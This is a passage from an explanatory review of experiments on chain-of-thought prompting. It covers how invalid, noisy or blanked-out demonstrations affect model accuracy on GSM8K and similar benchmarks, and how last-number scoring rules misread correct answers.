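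Flan-PaLM scored between 63.8% and 65.8% whatever the rationales contained, compared with 21.8% under direct prompting. For this model, the demonstrations only needed some written working before the answer, as the format hypothesis predicts. Its instruction tuning had included arithmetic and factual questions with written-out reasoning, so it had already learned how to do the task. PaLM, which had not had that tuning, fell to 16.4% with irrelevant rationales. The newer text-davinci-003 lost only 3 points with invalid reasoning but 38 with irrelevant rationales.

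From this pattern Wang and colleagues concluded that damaged demonstrations reduce performance less when a model has more prior knowledge of the task, and that demonstrations mainly bring out reasoning skills acquired in training. They saw a drawback in this reliance on training, since the models would have failed if the demonstrations had been meant to elicit invalid reasoning. Such a model may also ignore a prompt that correctly specifies an unusual task.

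### Logical errors on harder tasks

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and critics objected that the tasks were also fairly easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. The tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to working out dates. For each task, the researchers rewrote the rationales in three demonstrations so that they reached the correct answer through nonsensical or invalid steps.

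In one demonstration, the question is the value of "not ((not not True))". The invalid rationale is that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" must mean "not True". Applying the same mistaken rule again cancels the first error and gives the correct answer, False. In another, tomorrow is 11/12/2019 and the question is the date a year ago. The rationale wrongly puts today at 11/12/2018 but still ends with the correct answer, 11/11/2018.

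On average across the 23 tasks, Codex did best with valid rationales and slightly worse with invalid ones, and both beat direct prompting. Results varied widely between tasks, and no prompt was best on all of them. Rationales helped Codex mainly on the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks, they helped only a little or even hurt. If valid rationales don't improve performance on a task, making them invalid can't remove any improvement, so including such tasks in the average makes validity look less important than it may be where reasoning helps. The study tested only one model because of budget limits.

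While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published "valid" demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. In one, -41 turned into -61 halfway through a multiplication, but the rationale still arrived at 123, the correct product for -41. The original researchers confirmed the errors. People had been using these prompts successfully without noticing the mistakes, which agrees with the experiment, although an occasional mistake is much milder than a deliberately illogical rationale.

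GPT-4, a stronger model, showed a similar result when decoding simple ciphers. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked it to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With direct prompting, accuracy was close to zero at most shift sizes. A single demonstration that decodes "fgnl" into "stay" letter by letter raised average accuracy to 32%. They then replaced the decoded letters in the demonstration with random ones, but kept "stay" as the final answer. In another version, the instruction described a shift of 13 places while the demonstration used 14. GPT-4 did about as well in both cases as with the correct demonstration.

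The prompt also explained the cipher in words, so GPT-4 did not have to infer the method from the example. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters with asterisks in the demonstration and told the model to do the same in its reply, accuracy fell to about the level of direct prompting. Correct steps mattered much more in the model's own output than in the demonstration. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that incorrect rationales could work well if they were long enough.

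### Noisy rationales on unfamiliar arithmetic

The strongest contrary evidence comes from tasks that models do badly without demonstrations. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) kept the questions, the answers and all the valid steps, but inserted extra steps. Some were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the world's oceans, and others were wrong for the task.

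One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9. To add 86 and 57, the solver adds 6 + 7 to get 13 in base 10, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 makes 14, so the solver writes 5 and carries 1, and the answer is 154. The noisy version interrupts these steps with base-10 sums such as 13 + 8 = 21, then resumes the correct working unchanged.

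GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, received three demonstrations for each task. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on four of the five tasks. At the highest noise level, a base-9 rationale had six inserted steps and eight valid ones.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean rationales | Irrelevant steps, heaviest | Wrong steps, lightest | Wrong steps, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
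| Addition in base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Translating commands into action codes | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| Working out family relationships | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

In base 9, the heaviest noise removed all the benefit of the demonstrations. On family relationships, where the demonstrations had helped only a little, even the lowest level of wrong steps made the model less accurate than it was with no demonstrations. Google's Gemini Pro was better at base 9 but no more robust. Its accuracy was 88.0% with clean rationales, and a medium level of wrong steps lowered it by 66.8 points.

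These figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1, where the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. This randomness does not explain the falls, because at a temperature of 0, GPT-3.5 still scored 61.0% in base 9 with clean rationales and 5.0% with the heaviest noise. On most tasks, more demonstrations raised accuracy even when they were noisy, but heavy noise could reverse this in arithmetic. In base 9, going from one demonstration to three raised accuracy from 24.8% to 46.4% with clean rationales and from 17.5% to 23.2% with the fewest wrong steps, but lowered it from 11.3% to 6.0% with the most wrong steps.

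A noisy rationale of this kind contains far more valid reasoning than Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales, yet it did far more harm. The most plausible reason is that GPT-3.5 needed the demonstrations to learn the procedure. A model that has solved thousands of word problems in training can disregard a bad solution to another, but GPT-3.5's unaided accuracy in base 9 was only 7.2%. The inserted steps also repeatedly refer to base-10 addition, which the model has to avoid using. GPT-4's success with the corrupted cipher demonstrations fits this explanation, because the instruction there still supplied the method.

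Zhou and colleagues also mismatched the parts of the demonstrations without adding errors. Moving the three questions, so that each came before the rationale and answer of another, hardly changed accuracy in base 9 (45.5%, against 46.4%). Moving only the rationales lowered it to 34.5%. Irrelevant numbers had lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K much more, but all base-9 sums use one procedure, and a rationale for the wrong sum still demonstrates it correctly. On this task the model needed an error-free account of the method, but not the right pairing of question and solution.

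### Forty demonstrations instead of eight

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, returned to GSM8K with newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They swapped plus with minus and times with divide in the rationales but left the final answers correct, so the grove problem would contain the line 21 + 15 = 6. With four or five demonstrations, accuracy was nearly the same as with valid rationales, much as Wang and colleagues had found. With 40 demonstrations, accuracy fell by half on both GSM8K and a set of questions about dates.

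A third task, tracking whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips, showed little change even with 40 demonstrations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the task having only two possible answers, which lets the model connect questions with answers directly and bypass the faulty reasoning.

Swapping operators is harsher than Wang and colleagues' method because it produces false equations and repeats the same error in every demonstration, so the prompt consistently demonstrates a wrong rule. The experiment shows that whether invalid reasoning is harmless on GSM8K depends on the length of the prompt. With a handful of bad solutions, the model still relies mostly on what it learned in training, but several dozen can override that even on problems it could otherwise solve. The experiment can't show whether 40 rationales with unrelated errors would do as much damage.

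## Numbers, equations and wording changed one at a time

A rationale for a word problem contains numbers, equations and ordinary sentences, and the invalid rationales changed several of these at once. Other experiments changed only one and kept the rest, which makes it easier to tell which parts affect the model's performance.

### Three ablations in the original study

Wei and colleagues also tested three simpler explanations for CoT prompting's success when they introduced the method. For each explanation, they tested a prompt that should work about as well as a full rationale if the explanation were correct. They ran these prompts on GSM8K with two Google models, the largest PaLM and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

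| Possible explanation | Altered demonstrations | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale makes the model write down the equation it has to solve | Only an equation before the answer | Little better than direct prompting |
| A longer reply gives the model more computation before it answers | A row of dots, one for each character of the equation | About the same as direct prompting |
| The rationale brings up relevant knowledge from training | The full rationale, but after the answer | About the same as direct prompting |

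The gap between direct and CoT prompting was 39 points for PaLM, and none of these explanations accounts for much of it. Equations alone did help on problems with only one or two steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate directly into an equation.

The dots are a weaker test than they seem because a row as long as the equation is much shorter than a full rationale, so it gave the models less additional computation than CoT prompting does.

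Moving the rationale after the answer is more informative. The demonstrations still contained the same questions, correct reasoning and correct answers, yet nearly all the benefit disappeared. Having correct solutions in the prompt was therefore not enough. The model had to write out its own reasoning before answering, and the demonstrations helped by getting it to do so. This complicates every experiment of this kind, because a model tends to imitate the demonstrations, so changing them also changes the reasoning it writes.

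Ordinary differences in style mattered much less. Two other team members each wrote their own rationales for the same eight questions, and the original writer wrote a terser set. With LaMDA, every set beat direct prompting by a wide margin.

### Symbols, patterns and text

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, ran a much larger set of ablations. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, published a revised version with the same main results. They divided each demonstration into three components:

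- *Symbols* are the items the model reasons about, such as the numbers in a GSM8K problem or the dates in a question about dates.
- *Patterns* are combinations of symbols, or a fixed structure that the rationales share. In GSM8K they are the equations.
- *Text* is everything else, including the people and objects in the story.

Most of their results come from a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. They used the full GSM8K test set and the eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues wrote, and averaged three runs with the demonstrations in different orders. They did not change the test questions.

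In one demonstration, the question is how many toys Shawn has if he starts with five and gets two each from his mom and dad. The table gives shortened versions of the altered rationales. The last column shows the share of the gain over direct prompting that remained after each change.

| Change | Rationale and answer | Accuracy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale (direct prompting) | The answer is 9. | 10.11% | 0% |
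| None (CoT prompting) | Shawn had 5 toys and got 2 from each parent, which is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 27.37% | 100% |
| Greek letters for numbers | Shawn had α toys and got β from each parent, which is λ more. α + λ = π. The answer is π. | 25.70% | 90% |
| Wrong equations | Shawn had 5 toys and got 2 from each parent, which is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 7. The answer is 9. | 24.39% | 83% |
| Inverted word order | With 5 toys, Shawn started. 2 from each parent, if he got, then that is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 23.22% | 76% |
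| Equations removed | Shawn had 5 toys and got 2 from each parent, which is 4 more. The answer is 9. | 21.46% | 66% |
| Different entities | Teddy had 5 cookies and got 2 each from Jenna and Rehan, which is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 16.60% | 38% |
| Equations only | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. The answer is 9. | 10.01% | None |

Correct arithmetic was one of the less important parts of the rationale. Rationales about the wrong people and objects hurt performance far more than rationales with false equations.

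### False equations and unusual numbers

The 3-point fall with wrong equations may not be real. Madaan and colleagues compared the prompts with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one prompt solved and the other did not. It gave a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence when a study makes this many comparisons. The other models they tested did not need correct equations either:

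| Model | Direct | CoT | Wrong equations | Equations removed | Different entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20.8% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 33.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 | 16.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.8% | 49.8% |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 53.9% | 51.1% |

GPT-3's apparent improvement with wrong equations is probably noise, since its CoT score varied by several points between runs.

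These demonstrations contain fewer errors than their description suggests. Every final answer in the prompts printed in the 2023 paper's appendix is correct, although an illustration in the paper shows a false sum leading to a false final answer. The errors also never spread from one step to the next. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, the rationale gives 32 + 42 as 50, but the next step uses the correct total, 74. That step gives 74 - 35 as 25, yet the final answer is still the correct one, 39. Every step therefore has the right numbers and operation, and only the result is false. The false results also follow no common rule that a model could pick up. These rationales are nearly the reverse of the invalid ones that Wang and colleagues wrote.

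Madaan and colleagues appear to have repeated this test by accident in the same study. In one prompt, they replaced the small numbers with larger ones, and four of the eight rationales now contain false equations, such as 677 + 2088 = 29 and 32 + 42 = 1374. One of the final answers is also wrong. PaLM scored 27.32% with this prompt, almost exactly the same as with the original demonstrations.

To test whether PaLM learns arithmetic from the demonstrations, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put decimals in them, so that Shawn starts with 5.5 toys. Accuracy over the whole test was 28.20%, about the same as with the ordinary demonstrations. Of the 124 test questions that contain decimals, PaLM answered 18 correctly only with the ordinary demonstrations and 6 only with the decimal ones. It was evidently using arithmetic it had learned in training.

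### What the equations contribute

The equations in the demonstrations did not have to be true, but leaving them out lowered PaLM's score by 6 points, probably because PaLM was then less likely to write out its own calculations. In one test question, a dog weighs 44 times as much as a 5-pound dog. After ordinary demonstrations, PaLM correctly wrote 44 × 5 = 220. After demonstrations without equations, it worked out every earlier weight correctly but gave the last one as 216 pounds without writing the multiplication. A false equation in a demonstration still encourages the model to write its own equations, which it usually calculates correctly.

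On GSM8K, three of the four models kept most of the gain from CoT prompting over direct prompting when patterns were removed. PaLM scored 21.46%, 11 points above direct prompting and 6 below CoT prompting, so it kept two-thirds of the gain. GPT-3 kept 70% and the largest PaLM 87%, while Codex kept only 28%. These results do not support Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's summary that removing patterns reduced accuracy to about the level of direct prompting.

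The summary fits the other tasks better. On questions about dates, PaLM scored 34.19% when the demonstrations had no consistent pattern, against 31.61% with direct prompting and 45.18% with CoT prompting. On sorting lists of digits, the corresponding scores were 45.0%, 46.0% and 60.6%. But a "pattern" means something different in each task. For sorting, the altered demonstrations mixed several formats, including lists in descending order, so the test measured the effect of inconsistent patterns more than that of absent ones. The 2023 version calls these prompts "inconsistent" and drops the comparison with direct prompting, though a table caption still says that the absence of patterns could be catastrophic.

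### What the words contribute

PaLM did no better with equations only than with direct prompting, because without sentences it had nowhere to state facts that the question leaves out. For example, when asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, it added up the animals and answered 17. With full rationales, it first stated that dogs and cats have four legs and birds have two, and then answered 48.

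Besides removing the words, the equations-only prompt merges the steps, which may cause some of the loss. The golf-ball problem, for example, becomes 58 - 23 - 2 = 33, without the intermediate 35. A model that imitates this has to turn a whole question into one formula before calculating any intermediate result.

A different task suggests that bare steps can help when they remain separate. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, removed the sentences from rationales and kept only the "computation trace", the sequence of intermediate results. One of their tasks, LetCat, is to join the last letters of several words. For "Lady Gaga", a trace would contain little more than "y", "a" and "ya". On this task, traces alone could improve on demonstrations with no explanation, but accuracy was more than 20 points lower than with full rationales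 for both OPT, an openly released model, and OpenAI's davinci.

Ye and colleagues also changed the computations in the rationales, and accuracy again fell. They concluded that models generally follow the explanations in a prompt and that both components contribute. The computations mattered more in these experiments than they did when false equations were used on GSM8K.

The people and objects in the sentences also have to match the question. When the demonstrations answered a question about Shawn's toys with a rationale about Teddy's cookies, PaLM often made similar substitutions, such as writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. PaLM kept only 38% of the gain, even though the numbers and equations in the demonstrations were all correct. The larger PaLM kept 81%.

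More disruptive changes to the wording lowered accuracy more. Madaan and colleagues shuffled the words of the rationales in two ways, and PaLM's accuracy fell to 17.0% and 10.8%. When they gave each question a sound rationale from another example, accuracy fell to 3.0%, far below direct prompting. Like the irrelevant rationales that Wang and colleagues wrote, these demonstrations consistently taught the model to ignore the question.

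Grammar had a smaller effect on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 4 points when Madaan and colleagues wrote the rationales in the inverted word order of Yoda, a character in the *Star Wars* films. Using it only in the questions made no difference (27.09%). They argue that models do better with sentence types common on the web, but their Codex results complicate this. Codex scored 60.8% with Yoda's word order and only 53.0% with rationales in the passive voice, which is surely more common. In the example printed in the paper, the passive version also replaced the equals sign with "is". Another version, with nested clauses, left out the equation and scored 55.5%. Codex was very sensitive to missing equations, so these losses may have had little to do with grammar.

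### When false content hides the task

False content did much more harm on a sports task, in which the model decides whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. In the correct rationale, Murray is a basketball player and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes. The false version changes basketball to soccer in both claims.

With false rationales, PaLM's accuracy fell from 93.67% to 46.02%, which is worse than the 71.08% it scored with direct prompting, where it saw no rationales. The appendix gives two other averages for the same test, 48.50% and 53.7%, but all three are close to guessing. Codex's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 53.5%.

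Madaan and colleagues attribute the contrast with GSM8K to how clearly each question states its task. "How many toys does he have now?" states the task, whatever answer the demonstrations give for 5 + 4. The sports question asks only whether a sentence is plausible, so the rationale has to show that the task is to check whether a real player and a real activity belong to the same sport. Demonstrations that assign sports at random no longer show this. The model may also have imitated these demonstrations by naming sports at random in its own replies, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

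Either way, the result rules out a general claim that a demonstration's content can be false as long as its format is right, because the false sports rationales have the same sentence structure and length as the true ones. The results with noisy base-9 rationales also count against this claim.

The opposite claim, that false demonstrations can improve performance, has much weaker support. Madaan and colleagues base it on sorting, where putting some digits in the wrong order raised PaLM's accuracy from 60.6% to 64.8%. But their averages over three runs are 61.9% with the correct order and 61.5% with the wrong one.

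### Why a Greek letter is not a blank

The Greek-letter prompt is relevant to whether demonstrations need correct answers because none of its eight demonstrations ends in a number. PaLM still kept 90% of the gain, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). PaLM also tended to solve the same problems with this prompt as with the ordinary CoT prompt. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 between those two prompts and only 0.10 between direct and CoT prompting. Only 13% of the replies contained Greek letters, so PaLM usually used numbers when the question had them.

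The largest PaLM scored 59.0% with Greek letters, close to its usual 60.8%, while Codex fell to 56.5%. These figures may be unreliable, because their source table seems to swap the Greek-letter and decimal results for the smaller PaLM.

The answers in these demonstrations are still correct, but they are written as symbols. If Shawn has α toys and gets λ more, then α + λ = π correctly states how to find the total, and π is the correct answer. Each letter stands for the same quantity in the question, the rationale and the equation, so the demonstration still shows which quantities to combine and how. The experiment shows that PaLM did not need particular numerical answers. It does not test demonstrations whose answers are wrong for their questions.

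When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh deleted the numbers from the demonstrations, accuracy fell to about 12%, less than half the score with Greek letters and barely above direct prompting. An equation without its numbers contains only operators, so nothing connects it to the quantities in the question.

Other placeholders fall between these extremes. Madaan and colleagues replaced many of the dates in the date questions with the single word "DATE". PaLM then scored 37.41%, keeping only 43% of the gain, although the paper describes abstract placeholders as having little or no effect. Much of the loss probably occurred because using one word for several different dates, instead of separate letters, hides how the dates relate.

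The sports task shows another limit, because the effect depended on which item was replaced. Replacing the activity in the demonstrations with "ACTIVITY" barely changed accuracy (92.11%), and replacing the athlete with "PERSON" lowered it only to 85.9%. Replacing the sport lowered it to 64.59%, below direct prompting. The model can copy the athlete and the activity from the test question, but it has to recall the sport, and the demonstrations taught it to write a placeholder instead. When asked whether Norman Powell could have committed a blocking foul, PaLM wrote that he was a "SPORT1" player and that the foul was part of "SPORT2", then answered no. When the placeholders stood for the athlete or the activity, it named basketball in both places and answered yes.

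A placeholder can therefore preserve most of a demonstration's benefit if the surrounding sentences still show what it stands for and what the model should replace it with. A demonstration that consists only of "xxx" has no such sentences, so the success of Greek letters is no reason to expect it to work as well.

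## Questions and answers replaced with "xxx" on GSM8K

The Greek-letter demonstrations hid the numbers but kept the sentences around them. Cheng and colleagues instead replaced whole parts of the demonstrations with "xxx". Accuracy on GSM8K fell as they blanked out more, and they concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model how to lay out its answer. However, the scoring program they used for this test marked some correct replies wrong, which affects how to interpret those drops in accuracy.

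### Three stages of blanking

Cheng and colleagues first posted their study in June 2025. Most of the models they tested date from 2024: Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. They added two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, for comparison.

All the models in the main experiments were instruction-tuned. In early trials, base models often repeated themselves or added a new question after their answer. Leaving them out made the results more stable but narrower. The instruction-tuned models probably needed demonstrations less than the base models in the earlier studies did.

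Every prompt contained the instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the zero-shot condition is zero-shot CoT, the stricter of the two possible baselines. The few-shot prompts used the eight demonstrations written by Wei and colleagues, or only two, four or six of them in some runs. The instruction accompanies each demonstration and the test question, so a prompt with eight demonstrations contains it nine times.

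The table shows what the three alterations do to the demonstration about the grove.

| Condition | Question | Rationale | Answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | How many trees did the workers plant? | 15 trees at first, 21 after the planting, 21 - 15 = 6 | So the answer is 6. |
| Replace_Q | xxx | 15 trees at first, 21 after the planting, 21 - 15 = 6 | So the answer is 6. |
| Replace_QA | xxx | xxx | So the answer is ... |
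| Replace_All | xxx | xxx | xxx |

The "A" in Replace_QA stands for the whole reply, so this condition removes the rationale as well. The template stays in place throughout.

Accuracy was lower with Replace_QA than with Replace_Q, and lower still with Replace_All, which scored about the same as zero-shot prompting. Intact demonstrations consistently scored higher than zero-shot prompting. The paper's discussion gives the order of the conditions but not how much accuracy dropped between them. Cheng and colleagues took the pattern to confirm that demonstrations guide the format of the answer more than the reasoning.

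They reported no error bars, reasoning that greedy decoding gives the same reply every time. This removes one source of variation, but scores would still change with different questions or demonstrations. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on GSM8K is about 0.8 percentage points. A consistent order across several models is better evidence than any single small difference, although the models' results aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions after the same demonstrations.

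### How the scorer misread correct answers

The prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, but the scorer took the last number in the reply. Cheng and colleagues found this scoring rule in two open evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass (which they used) and Open-Instruct.

One of the printed replies answers a GSM8K question about Marissa, who is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. The question asks how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. At that average, 12 miles take 12 / 4 = 3 hours. She has used 2 hours and has 12 - 4 - 2 = 6 miles left, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour in the remaining hour.

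The model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the scorer extracted 12 and marked the reply wrong. This would happen if the reply ended with a sentence such as "Marissa must walk at `\boxed{6}` miles per hour to finish the 12-mile trail on time."

A model would be marked wrong for the same reason if it gave a time as 45 minutes and then added that this is 0.75 hours, or if it checked its arithmetic after the boxed answer.

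Other software uses different rules. The documentation for the evaluation framework EvalScope says that GSM8K answers should be in the box so that the software can extract them. By default, EvalScope also puts four demonstrations in the prompt. The model-training toolkit XTuner has a "flexible" GSM8K rule that takes the last number. The "strict" rule in another toolkit, Oumi, accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, which also tests the model's formatting, according to a comment in the code.

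The table applies the three kinds of rule to four possible endings of a reply. The correct answer is 6 in every case.

| End of the reply | Last number | Number in the box | Number after "####" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... at `\boxed{6}` miles per hour to finish the 12-mile trail on time." | 12 (wrong) | 6 (right) | None (wrong) |
| "So the answer is 6." | 6 (right) | None (wrong) | None (wrong) |
| "So the answer is `\boxed{6}`." | 6 (right) | 6 (right) | None (wrong) |
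| "#### 6" | 6 (right) | None (wrong) | 6 (right) |

Every rule marks some correct replies wrong, so a scorer is fair only if the prompt specifies the format the scorer reads. The toolkits use their rules to calculate rewards during training, so a model trained with them also learns to end its replies in a particular way.

Cheng and colleagues corrected the error by changing the script to take the number inside the box that the instruction had requested. They first applied the correction only to zero-shot prompting. Its accuracy rose substantially, above that of every uncorrected few-shot condition.

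This is strong evidence that the old scoring rule underestimated zero-shot prompting. Greedy decoding produces the same replies both times, so better reasoning cannot explain the higher score. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B showed the same scoring problem in a separate test.

### How demonstrations can raise the score

All eight demonstrations end with the answer line, so a model that imitates them adds no remark about a 12-mile trail.

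If a model solves a share *s* of the problems, and the scorer misreads a share *m* of its correct replies, the measured accuracy is

*s*(1 − *m*).

This ignores the occasional wrong solution that ends in the right number. Demonstrations can raise the measured accuracy by raising *s*, lowering *m* or both. The last-number scorer measures only the product, so its score doesn't show which of these happened.

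The following figures are invented to show how serious the problem is. In one case, the demonstrations change only the format of the replies, while in the other they also help the model solve more problems.

| Condition | Only the format changes | Reasoning improves too |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90% solved, 15% misread: 76.5% | 90% solved, 15% misread: 76.5% |
| Intact demonstrations | 90% solved, 1% misread: 89.1% | 93% solved, 4% misread: 89.3% |
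| Replace_Q | 90% solved, 3% misread: 87.3% | 92% solved, 5% misread: 87.4% |
| Replace_QA | 90% solved, 8% misread: 82.8% | 91% solved, 9% misread: 82.8% |
| Replace_All | 90% solved, 15% misread: 76.5% | 90% solved, 15% misread: 76.5% |
| Zero-shot, read from the box | 90% solved, none misread: 90.0% | 90% solved, none misread: 90.0% |

The measured scores are almost identical in the two columns, and both match the pattern Cheng and colleagues reported. Accuracy falls at each stage, Replace_All returns to the zero-shot level, and the corrected zero-shot score is the highest. Yet the demonstrations do help the model solve problems in the second column.

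Comparing corrected zero-shot scores with uncorrected few-shot scores is also misleading, because the correction removes misreadings only from the zero-shot scores. In the second column of the invented figures, zero-shot prompting appears to win by 90.0% to 89.3%, although the model solves 93% of the problems when it has demonstrations. Few-shot replies are probably misread less often, but there is no reason to assume that they are never misread.

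The comparison is fair only if both sets of answers are taken from the box. Cheng and colleagues did this in later experiments, where demonstrations gave most of the stronger models no clear advantage. Those experiments support their conclusion much better than the first comparison does.

The last-number score is still useful for some purposes. If a program uses the last number in each reply, a model that puts its answer last is more useful, and demonstrations that teach this are worth including. Cheng and colleagues accept that such a scorer may be suitable for measuring how consistently a model keeps to a format. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of reasoning.

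### Which stages are informative

The last of the three stages is the clearest. Replace_QA and Replace_All differ only in the answer line, and a phrase like "So the answer is" contains no arithmetic or method. It is unlikely to help a model work out Marissa's speed, but it could plausibly encourage the model to end its reply with a number. The higher score for Replace_QA is therefore good evidence that part of the benefit comes from format.

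The drop from Replace_Q to Replace_QA is harder to interpret because Replace_QA removes the whole rationale. The rationale shows a method, but it also shows the length and format of a reply, which should be a few short sentences and an equation. Without the rationale, a model might reason worse, or it might reason equally well in a longer reply that the scorer is more likely to misread, so the reasoning and format hypotheses both predict a drop.

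Replace_Q removes the question, but most of the demonstrations still state its facts in the rationale. For example, the tree-planting rationale begins with the facts that there were 15 trees at first and 21 after the planting, which is enough to reconstruct the problem. A high score with Replace_Q would therefore show only that models can do without a second copy of the problem.

The results for Ministral-8B are harder to explain by format alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may have encouraged this model to reason too simply, which made them less effective. If so, the demonstrations changed both how the model reasoned and how it ended its replies, and the two effects worked against each other.

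The Replace_All score could also reflect effects that offset each other. A model that solves 90% of the problems but has 15% of its correct replies misread scores 76.5%, the same as a model that solves 85% and has 10% misread. Equal scores for Replace_All and zero-shot prompting therefore don't prove that eight blank demonstrations left the model's reasoning unchanged.

If the newer models had imitated the blank demonstrations, they would have answered "xxx" and scored close to zero. They evidently kept answering the test question instead, probably because they were following the instruction beside it. PaLM did copy from its demonstrations on the sports task, where it repeated the word "SPORT1".

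The order of the blanking also limits what it can show. A demonstration has three parts that an experimenter can keep or blank out (the question, the rationale and the answer line), which makes eight possible combinations. The experiment covers four of them:

| Question | Rationale | Answer line | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | Intact |
| Blank | Kept | Kept | Replace_Q |
| Blank | Blank | Kept | Replace_QA |
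| Blank | Blank | Blank | Replace_All |
| Kept | Kept | Blank | Not among the three alterations |
| Kept | Blank | Kept | Not among the three alterations |
| Kept | Blank | Blank | Not among the three alterations |
| Blank | Kept | Blank | Not among the three alterations |

The answer line is blanked last, after everything else. Blanking it lowers the score, but might have made no difference if the rationale had still been there. Suppose that either part is enough to teach the model to stop after its answer. Blanking the rationale first would then leave the score unchanged, and the whole loss would come when the answer line was blanked. The opposite order would make the rationale look essential instead. The real scores fell at both stages, so the two parts are not perfect substitutes, but each part's share of the loss could still depend on the order.

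Two additions would make the test much more informative. The first is to score the replies from all the blanked conditions by the number in the box. If the drops in accuracy disappeared, they came from misread answers, and if they remained, the text that was blanked out had also helped the models solve problems. The second is to add a zero-shot prompt that tells the model to write nothing after the box. If that closed the gap under the old scorer, a one-sentence instruction would have the same effect as the demonstrations.

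### Missing answers and wrong answers

Even with perfect scoring, these conditions could not show whether the answers in demonstrations have to be correct, because none of them includes a wrong answer. The intact form and Replace_Q both have the correct answer, 6, and Replace_All has no answer.

Replace_QA does not test whether correct answers matter, because an answer can be right or wrong only if the demonstration contains a problem. The condition's definition says it keeps the phrase "So the answer is ...", where the ellipsis could stand for the true number or for a gap. Even if the number were kept, "So the answer is 6" would follow a question that consists of "xxx".

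Whether the final numbers are kept affects what this condition can show about format. If they are kept, the demonstrations show that a reply ends in a plain number. If they are removed, the demonstrations show only the words that come before the number. A benefit from those words alone would be more striking, because the model would have to infer what belongs after them.

Testing whether correct answers matter requires readable questions followed by false answers, as in experiments with false answer lines. A false solution looks like a real one, whereas a row of "xxx" gives the model no method to follow or number to copy.

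GPT-3.5, for example, was less accurate with the noisy rationales about family relationships than with no demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues used newer models and easier problems, so such errors might have affected their models less, but blank demonstrations do not test this.

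## GSM8K and MATH after the scoring is corrected

In their later comparisons, Cheng and colleagues extracted the boxed answer from both zero-shot and few-shot replies. Demonstrations did not clearly help the stronger models, but they helped some weaker ones a lot.

### Demonstrations chosen by seven methods

The first experiments always used the same eight demonstrations, so a poor choice could have hidden a benefit. Cheng and colleagues therefore used seven selection methods to draw new ones from each benchmark's training problems.

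| Method | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any problems |
| TopK | The problems most similar to the test question |
| Complexity-based | Problems whose solutions have the most steps |
| Fast-Votek | A varied set |
| MMR | A balance between similarity and variety |
| DPP | The best set as a whole, rather than the best individual problems |
| EXPLORA | Whole sets, which it evaluates without using the model's confidence |

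With eight demonstrations, the stronger models usually scored about the same as or lower than they did with zero-shot prompting, regardless of the method used to select the demonstrations. Changing the number of demonstrations made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. On GSM8K, complexity-based selection with four or six demonstrations sometimes beat zero-shot prompting by about 0.2 percentage points. On MATH, nearly every prompt with demonstrations scored below zero-shot.

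A lead of 0.2 points on GSM8K amounts to two or three problems, which is far less than the sampling error.

| | GSM8K at 90% accuracy | MATH at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 1,319 | 5,000 |
| Standard error of one score | √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319) ≈ 0.8 points | √(0.75 × 0.25 / 5,000) ≈ 0.6 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two independent scores | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

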